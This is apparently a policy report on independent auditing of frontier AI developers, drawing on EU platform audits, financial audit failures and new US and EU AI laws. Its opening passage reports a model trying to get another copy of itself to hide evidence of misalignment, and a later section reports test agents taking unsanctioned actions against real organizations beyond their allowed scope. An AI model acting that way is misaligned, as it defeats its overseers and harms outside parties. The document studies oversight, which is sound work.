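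This makes an improvement in test results hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, since more dangerous tendencies would then probably come to light too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This concern is plausible, because the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR writes that ordinary tests before release can't settle the matter, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems. With such access, an auditor could, for instance, compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of what it did when the company's staff used it for real work.

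### The costs and dangers of access

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal work. It argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods and specialist knowledge. The Forum is probably right, although it represents developers, who would like to keep control of testing. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and no outsider could redo months of a developer's work in that time. This is a reason to use both kinds of testing, but not to trust internal tests without checks.

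There is more disagreement over access. The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", and wants training data and model weights protected. Brundage and colleagues want access to be as deep as the audit's purpose requires, and their higher levels of access include the weights. They suggest ways to lower the risk, such as letting only part of the audit team see certain information, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also want auditors to be free to choose their own tests and criteria, since a company that picks them can avoid its weak points.

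Confidentiality affects what the public learns even when the developer and evaluator have a good relationship. METR tested Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

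Testing also takes a lot of work. The Forum notes that replication takes time and computing power, and that few organizations are qualified to do it. Bowman and colleagues expect exchanges with other developers to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, partly because of logistics. They think publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more models with less effort. An auditor would still need some private tests, since models can learn published ones in training.

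A test of dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In July 2026 AISI was testing models' hacking skills in cyber ranges, which simulate real networks. OpenAI says that the agents had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and that the prompt named the networks they could attack and listed several systems that were out of scope. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the filters to measure the models' full ability.

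AISI reported that some of the agents went beyond the simulation and took sustained, unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. It counted 19 such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Two involved Sol, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5. The agents had internet access, and a safer test without it might have missed this behaviour.

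The developers and testers have since tightened their precautions. In August, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to outside testers who run higher-risk evaluations of Astra. On 1 October, AISI described the changes it had made to its testing environment and the work that remained. An auditor who commissions a test like this should ask how the tester will contain the model, who will watch it run, and who can stop it.

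## Audits in other fields that relied on company statements

New tests cost money and can go wrong, so an auditor may be tempted to rely on the company's statements instead. Auditors in other fields have dealt with this temptation for longer. Some of their audits are public, and in a few cases later events showed what the auditors had missed.

### What Europe asks of a platform's auditor

The closest comparison is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their own services and to pay an outside auditor to check their compliance every year. The auditor checks whether the company met its legal duties and any voluntary commitments it made under the Act's codes of conduct.

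The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023, sets the detailed rules and requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. Before the audit starts, the platform must describe its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must then give the auditor access to data, computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. The platform may not interfere with the auditor's methods or choice of samples, and the audit report must include their contract as an annex.

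The auditor must always test the platform's controls and analyse the evidence on each duty. But direct tests of compliance, such as running the platform's recommendation algorithm in a simulated environment, are required only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers the tests necessary. An auditor who trusts the company at the outset can therefore do less testing, which makes them less likely to find a reason to doubt it.

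The platform also influences the standard it has to meet, because the auditor bases the audit criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform aims to answer complaints within two weeks, the auditor starts from two weeks. An auditor who thinks that is too slow can say so, but the verdict is still "positive with comments" if the platform met its benchmark and the auditor accepts that it complied. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the early reports, since readers can at least see what the platform was measured against.

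The rules require the auditor to judge whether a platform's safeguards against risk are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and to compare how the platform dealt with each risk before and after it introduced them. The auditor therefore reviews whether the safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the platform complied. No AI developer commits to such a review as explicitly in its safety framework.

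The European Commission's definition of a misstatement would be worth copying into contracts with AI auditors. It covers errors and omissions in the testing environment as well as false statements in documents. Under this definition, an AI developer would be making a misstatement if it gave its auditor a better-behaved version of a model than the one customers use, even if everything it wrote was true.

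### What the auditors concluded

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, sorted their conclusions by platform. Adding up her figures gives these totals:

| Auditor's conclusion | Number of requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 1,063 | 81% |
| Partly compliant | 93 | 7% |
| Not compliant | 39 | 3% |
| No verdict because of an official investigation | 53 | 4% |
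| Inconclusive | 57 | 4% |

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports 11% negative opinions for the same year, which looks much worse than Zornetta's 3%. The two figures are consistent if KPMG counts as negative the requirements that Zornetta lists as partly compliant, and both exclude cases with no verdict. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how the audit system looks.

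The overall opinions sound far harsher than the individual ones because a single negative individual opinion is supposed to make the overall opinion negative. In the second round in 2025, KPMG found that 19 of 23 audits were negative overall, although only 6% of the individual opinions were negative. If AI auditors adopted the same rule, a developer that published one report a day late could get the same overall opinion as one that had skipped its safety tests.

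These audits provide some of the best evidence on whether published reports can be trusted. Platforms must regularly publish reports on how they moderate content, and they knew an auditor would check those reports. Even so, only 12 of the 19 platforms fully met the basic reporting requirement in the first round. Facebook and Instagram left out restrictions on users' ability to earn money, and gave some breakdowns for ordinary posts but not for content from businesses. A careful reader might have noticed those gaps, but in the second round auditors also found something no one could have detected from the reports alone, which was that some published figures didn't match the platforms' internal data.

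Zornetta found that most of the auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own processes and documents, with little sign of independent testing. Platforms have to send an explanation of each moderation decision to a public EU database, but few auditors systematically compared the database with the platforms' reports. Because both come from the platforms, agreement would have been weak evidence that the reports were accurate, but a mismatch would have been a clear sign that something was wrong.

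Auditors were most cautious about the duty to assess and reduce risks to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. For example, platforms must assess a new feature's risks before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this, but none of those three said that a particular feature should have been assessed, which would have required them to decide for themselves what counts as critical.

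An AI auditor would face the same difficulty with a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized" and might well respond in the same way. The audit report would then give sensible advice about paperwork without determining whether the model was safe to release.

Verdicts can also change sharply from year to year. In the first round, Wikipedia was the only service to comply with all of its applicable requirements, 77 in total. In the second round, with the same auditor, it had the highest share of negative opinions. Part of the change may come from KPMG's counting method. Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every requirement in the article.

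### Why auditors gave no opinion

In the first round, auditors declined to reach a verdict on 110 of 1,305 requirements, or about 8%, which the rules allow if the auditor explains why. In 57 of these cases the evidence was inadequate. Booking.com accounted for 30 of them, out of 80 requirements that applied to it, and the retailer Zalando for 18.

Verdicts like these are useful because readers learn that the company couldn't show it had complied, which a generous pass would have hidden. An AI auditor who can't find dated test records for a model should be equally willing to write "inconclusive".

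The other 53 cases are harder to defend. They involved AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the European Commission was already investigating. The European Contact Group, a coalition of accounting firms, had advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where a duty was under investigation, because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. He notes that another scholar, Daniel Holznagel, doubts that the law permits these disclaimers, and that the Commission hasn't settled the question.

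The practice leaves the public with no independent opinion on the duties where there is most reason to suspect a problem. It continued in the second round, when auditors reached no conclusion on the main risk duties at 17% to 18% of the services. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. X, formerly Twitter, was in much the same position but got a negative overall opinion, even though its auditor had reached no negative conclusion on any duty. Under the European Commission's rules, an overall opinion should not be negative unless the auditor has reached a negative conclusion on at least one duty.

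An auditor nearly always lacks some evidence that a regulator might have. The honest course is to report what the evidence so far supports and mention any open investigation. AI developers' contracts with auditors could specify that an open investigation is not a reason to withhold findings.

### X changes its auditor

X had hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI isn't one of the big accounting firms, and it ignored the coalition's advice. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but couldn't produce the assessment. FTI also reached no conclusion on whether X kept the supporting documents for its risk assessments, because it couldn't verify that the documents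 existed. Auditors passed the other platforms on this point.

But FTI wasn't always strict. After reviewing X's internal processes, it concluded that the company gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires. The Commission had accused X of failing to do so, as Zornetta notes. A researcher who had applied for access could have told FTI what happened, which FTI couldn't learn from a description of the process.

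X declined to follow FTI's risk recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law meant. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the accounting coalition. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Albert takes this to suggest that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor. X may have had other reasons, and the law doesn't require companies to keep the same auditor and limits how long they can. Still, of the 19 companies that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had switched.

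AI developers could shop for a favourable auditor more easily than companies whose audits are mandatory, since most outside reviews of AI developers are voluntary. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and an official "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A simpler protection would be for a developer to publish its reasons whenever it changes auditors, along with any of the old auditor's recommendations that it hasn't carried out.

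The DSA already covers one AI developer, OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. The extra duties that come with this status apply from January 2027, so the first audit report should be complete by about the start of 2028. It will cover risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, elections and public security. An auditor could give OpenAI a clean report on these risks without checking whether the company had followed its Preparedness Framework.

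By then there will be plenty of earlier audits to compare it with. A third round of reports was appearing in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) built a public library for searching all the rounds together, which they describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that became final in 2012, Facebook had to commission an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. In December 2015, Facebook had learned from press reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data taken from Facebook users through a quiz app.

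In a 2018 critique, the privacy lawyer Megan Gray argued that people mistook assessments under FTC orders for audits. She said an assessor could satisfy an order by relying largely on management's statements about its own programme.

The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement and tightened the rules for assessors. Assessors now have to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves, and they may not base their findings primarily on management's assertions.

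An AI developer could already put that last rule into an auditor's contract. The auditor then couldn't conclude, for instance, that safeguards were running on release day if the only evidence was a signed letter from an executive. But the rule works best when the auditor has items to sample. An assessor at Facebook could pick 100 apps and check what data each could access. A claim that a model's risks are acceptable has no similar list of items to check, so an auditor who tested everything available might still depend on the developer's judgement.

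### New York's law on hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary. The law was meant to give the public a simple number, so the auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75.

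In 2024, a team led by Lucas Wright reported checking the websites of 391 employers and finding published audits from only 18. The team couldn't determine how many of the others had broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does this. If an employer decides the law doesn't apply and publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law.

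The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had otherwise waited for complaints, but candidates can hardly complain if they don't know that a machine rejected them.

Safety frameworks have the same weakness, since many of their duties begin only when the developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold. An auditor who reviews only the models that the developer placed above the threshold will miss any that it wrongly placed below. The auditor should also sample the models placed below the threshold and check the reasons. Once an employer accepts that New York's law applies, everyone knows what to calculate, an advantage that AI safety lacks.

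### Wirecard's missing money

Financial auditors have agreed measures and outside records, but their audits can still fail if they don't use them. EY for years approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company that claimed to hold large sums in escrow accounts in Asia. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three of those years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about an account that supposedly held up to €1 billion. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly managed the money.

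By then Wirecard said the money was at two banks in the Philippines. During the audit of its 2019 accounts, the banks told EY that the documents showing the balances were spurious. EY refused to approve the accounts, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist, and within days it filed for insolvency. EY was checking much the same claim about the same client as before, but this time the banks' own answer exposed the fraud.

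Auditors can check some of an AI developer's claims with a third party, as they check a company's cash balance with its bank. A developer that rents its computers can't easily hide a large training run if the cloud provider shows the auditor its usage records. An outside tester can confirm how many days it had with a model and what it found. The auditor should contact the provider and the tester directly, using contact details that didn't come from the developer, because a developer that forges documents could also supply a contact who will falsely confirm them.

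The comparison with financial audits doesn't hold for most of the important claims. A bank keeps a record of how much money is in an account, in a currency whose meaning is agreed, but no outside institution keeps a record of how dangerous a model is, and two competent testers may disagree about how to measure it. If the developer owns its data centres, it may also hold the only record of whether a filter was on during a given day. An auditor can ask for logs that the developer can't alter unnoticed, but only if someone set them up beforehand.

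## What laws and regulators require as evidence

An auditor can insist on seeing a developer's private records only if a law or a contract gives them the right. Most new laws on frontier AI require developers to publish more about their work, but few require anyone else to check it.

| Rule | Must an outsider look beyond the company's own report? | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, an independent auditor must do so every year from 2028 | The framework, a report on each model, and a redacted audit report with a summary |
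| California, SB 53 | No | The framework and a report on each model |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Much the same as in California |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, they regulate auditors but don't make anyone hire one | The state's criteria for auditors and a register of them |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly: companies that signed the Code need outside tests, with exceptions, and the European Commission may demand evidence | At most, summaries of the framework and model reports |
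| White House accord | Yes, but the promise is voluntary | Whatever the companies choose to publish |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | The FTC can demand internal records if it chooses | Usually nothing, unless the FTC brings a case |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Hunton, 2026). It is the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*. A company counts as large if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

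Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which contains the main duties. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its framework. The auditor therefore has to check that the company published a system card and that its contents are true.

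The ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer writes that its filters were running on the day of a release, but the logs show they were off for one group of customers. The auditor would then need to find out what the people who wrote the statement had checked, by reading their messages or talking to them.

This is a compliance review. The Act requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its thresholds and protects its model weights, but sets no minimum standard for the thresholds or the protection.

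The required audit also doesn't cover incident reporting under Section 15. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred, or within 24 hours of discovering that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the auditor doesn't have to compare those reports with the developer's internal incident log.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July caused no known injuries, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute each of these conditions.

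#### What the auditor can see

The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. That covers documents and presumably logs and test records. The Act doesn't mention interviews, access to a model or new tests. An auditor could argue that they need the model itself, and the company could reply that a model isn't "materials". The EU's rules for auditing online platforms avoid this dispute by listing computer systems, staff and premises. An Illinois auditor should use the contract to settle what they can access.

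The developer may stop the auditor from taking notes or copying documents, and may let them read documents only on its premises. These restrictions make leaks less likely, but an auditor without notes would struggle to trace a claim through hundreds of records, and nobody could properly review their work afterwards.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to an outside auditor. The Act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside auditors among those recipients. An employee who tells the auditor about a skipped test might have to rely on another law or a promise from the company for protection.

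Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. But the developer picks the auditor, and the Act doesn't prevent it from picking a different one the following year.

#### What the state receives

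The Act gives the state no right to the full audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send "a copy of the redacted report" to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either asks for access, the developer may still make redactions. Hunton reads the law the same way, but some summaries say the state gets the full report.

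The confusion may have come from another passage in the Act, which exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. This exemption keeps the full report confidential if the state obtains it, for example through a lawsuit, but doesn't entitle the state to receive it.

The developer makes the redactions and may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the original and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. METR commented on the redactions in its reviews of Anthropic, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to do so, even though the auditor may be the only outsider to see the original.

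The rest could still be useful. The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, which testers usually leave out of their reports on AI models. But the Act doesn't specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so readers should start with the description of the methods.

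The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get an audit and failing to follow the company's own framework, so an auditor's list of deviations could help the state sue the company that paid for the audit. This gives a developer reason to fix problems before the audit, but also to look for an auditor who won't find many.

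#### The objection that there are no standards

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, objected to the audit requirement, arguing that no standards exist for such audits. The objection is partly right. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for planning an audit, staying independent and weighing evidence, but there is no accepted standard for judging whether a test for bioweapons capability was sensitive enough.

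A compliance audit depends less on such a standard than an adequacy review would, because the company's framework supplies most of the criteria. If a developer promises to test every model before release and keep a record, an ordinary auditor can already check whether it did. TechNet's objection is much stronger when the promise is vague, though the company that wrote the promise is then partly at fault.

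In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, defends it by calling for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" and saying that Illinois can lead the country by setting clear expectations. She gives a reason to have audits but not a method for doing them. The start date leaves auditors and standard-setters more than a year to work on a method.

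### California and New York

The Illinois law follows a template from California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, publish a report when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

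New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a framework, public reports and incident reports. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the evidence in both states comes mainly from the developers.

SB 53 makes a published report more valuable as evidence because a materially false statement about a company's compliance with its framework can now lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. That gives the company's lawyers a reason to check a system card before it comes out. A dispute over whether a developer broke its framework, like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, can also become a legal case, in which the attorney general could seek internal records. The law also protects whistleblowers, but the state may not know to start a case unless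 an employee speaks up or someone notices a problem in the public documents.

#### California's rules for auditors

California passed two more laws in September 2026, both about auditors. The final text of the first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors it recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether the companies it assesses control it. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing a verifier for reasons such as false statements in an audit report or poor cybersecurity.

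SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Taking part gives a company little legal protection. If someone sues it over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

Each verifier must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance that affect its independence. The report doesn't have to include what the verifier found at any company, so the state could learn that a verifier used a sound test without learning that every client had passed it.

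An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and defined an audit to include assessing a system against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In the final law, a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, rather than whether a system is safe enough.

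The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct by auditors. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, or retaliate against employees who are whistleblowers. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the requirements if they meet certain conditions, presumably because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

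By 2029, California will have rules for auditors but won't require developers to hire one, while Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor but won't keep a register of them. A developer could hire a California-registered firm for its Illinois audit. Virginia may add another licensing scheme. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia's legislature has told a state commission to study one and recommend legislation. The coalition is an advocacy group that worked on the Illinois and California bills.

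### Europe's model reports and powers to test

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

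Under that chapter, a company sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must include information that is often missing from system cards. The company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. It must also describe the access and resources it gave its testers and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

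Five samples can expose a common fault but will often miss a rare one. Suppose a model looked harmless on a biology test because it refused a third of the questions. The chance that five random samples would include at least one refusal is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. If the fault affected only one answer in 20, the chance of seeing it would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should if the first five look odd or if a decision depends on the score.

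The Code also requires tests by qualified, independent outsiders, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it looked early enough for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of outside tests in its report.

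These outsiders test the model but don't check whether the company followed its own safety framework, which the company assesses itself at least once a year. If a company promises that its board will approve each release, the Code therefore gives the regulator only the company's own account of whether that happened.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand a model's technical documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

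A company that gives incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to the model, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission sent its first requests for information that month. Such a request can cover the test logs behind a system card, but the Commission decides whom to ask and what to ask for. It has said that companies that didn't sign the Code may receive more requests, because it knows less about how they comply. It must also protect trade secrets, and the public may never learn of a request that the company answers satisfactorily. Illinois, by contrast, requires every large developer to undergo an annual audit, whether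 or not anyone suspects a problem, and the public will see at least part of the result.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company promises four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside check, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

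Under the White House AI accord, companies will work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Because of the word "or", a company could hire a firm to attack its filters for a week and never let anyone examine its records. The phrase "as intended" means that auditors judge the company against its own plan. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to review 1% of what its AI agents do. If it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitor is operating as intended, even if 1% is far too little to catch a dangerous agent.

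The four layers, as The Western Journal quotes them, don't include a promise to publish the outsiders' findings. The accord also doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, so they will help write the standards for their own audits. That may be quicker than waiting for a government, and their engineers know the systems best, but the companies also have an interest in standards they can easily meet.

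Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In her example, a firm reports favourably on controls it helped a developer design, or agrees to a scope that leaves out major risks. Customers might then read the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

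Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent reviews of the assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman already provides accredited services, so it would probably gain business from such rules. Her examples are still sound, since a firm clearly shouldn't assess its own work. She also warns that if assurance costs too much, smaller developers will go without it.

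The Illinois Act deals with some of her concerns by banning financial interests between auditor and developer and requiring the auditor to disclose conflicts. A developer can also comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. The accord wouldn't qualify, because such a standard must cover incident reporting and require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. The signatories do accept that it "may make sense" to turn their promises into law as the technology develops.

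### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had been going on for weeks.

One of the FTC's main jobs is to stop companies from deceiving consumers. It can compel a company to hand over documents, answer written questions and give testimony, so unlike METR, it doesn't have to negotiate for access. If a developer advertised a safeguard that it knew didn't work, the agency could compare the advertisement with the developer's test results and emails, and sue if it found deception.

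An agency's investigation is a poor substitute for an audit. The agency chooses its own questions, which may have little to do with a company's safety framework, and normally keeps the evidence confidential. If it closes the inquiry without bringing a case, that doesn't show that the company kept its commitments, because a company can break a voluntary promise without illegally deceiving consumers.

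### The dispute over private verifiers

California's SB 813 grew out of a proposal to have government-licensed private firms do much of the checking. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which covers an earlier draft of the bill, lists Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, as its official source. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has argued that such firms could "insulate the facts" about AI safety from the political choices governments have to make.

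In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues against a plan for licensed firms to audit AI developers. As Scholl describes it, the government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes and licenses firms to check whether developers meet them. Developers can volunteer for a check and, if certified, get partial protection from lawsuits. The firms compete for customers, which is supposed to encourage them to invent better ways to measure safety. A firm can lose its licence if it fails to ensure that developers meet the standards. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023, in which private regulators could also impose penalties.

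This idea is attractive because politicians would decide how much risk is acceptable and specialists would measure it. Scholl doubts that anyone can separate the two jobs. He notes that the evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics, and he sees no reason to expect AI tests to fare better. His warning is fair, but it applies equally to tests that the government runs itself.

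His stronger argument is about who pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. If an agency was reluctant to give the top grade, the bank could go to a competitor. An honest agency would have lost customers immediately, while a lenient one faced penalties only years later, and those were too small to threaten its survival. The agencies had government recognition, as the AI verifiers would, but still gave grades that bore little relation to the risk.

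AI developers would have the same choice. Scholl expects verifiers to apply the government's minimum rules and compete on speed and price. Customers might not object. They may prefer a lightly checked model with more features, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. People who buy buildings, by contrast, want strict fire rules because they could be inside during a fire.

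The usual answer to this argument, that a firm that approves a disaster should lose its clients, is only partly right. Arthur Andersen did lose its clients after it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Scholl points out that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and that an accountant of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined only $745,000. Reputation works even less well for rare catastrophes, because a lenient AI verifier might collect fees for ten years before anything went wrong, with a record as clean as a careful verifier's.

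The state could instead assign verifiers to developers at random, so that no developer could reward leniency with repeat business. Scholl thinks this would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That may be too pessimistic, because the state could pay for research on tests directly, or give more work to verifiers whose earlier findings others had replicated. Random assignment is harder in a new field, though, because there may be only a few qualified firms, and some will have conflicts of interest.

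The final version of SB 813 is weaker than the plan Scholl criticizes. It gives developers no automatic protection from lawsuits, so they have less reason to hire a verifier, whether lenient or strict. His argument about incentives applies more directly to Illinois, where developers must pay for an audit and can choose the auditor. X's change of auditor under the Digital Services Act is consistent with his prediction.

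Financial regulators partly address this problem by inspecting auditors' work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regularly picks audits of American public companies and examines the auditors' files to see whether the evidence supports their opinions. Illinois officials couldn't do the same with only a redacted report. California's agency can remove a verifier for failing to meet standards, but it will receive summaries of methods and no audit files unless its rules require them.
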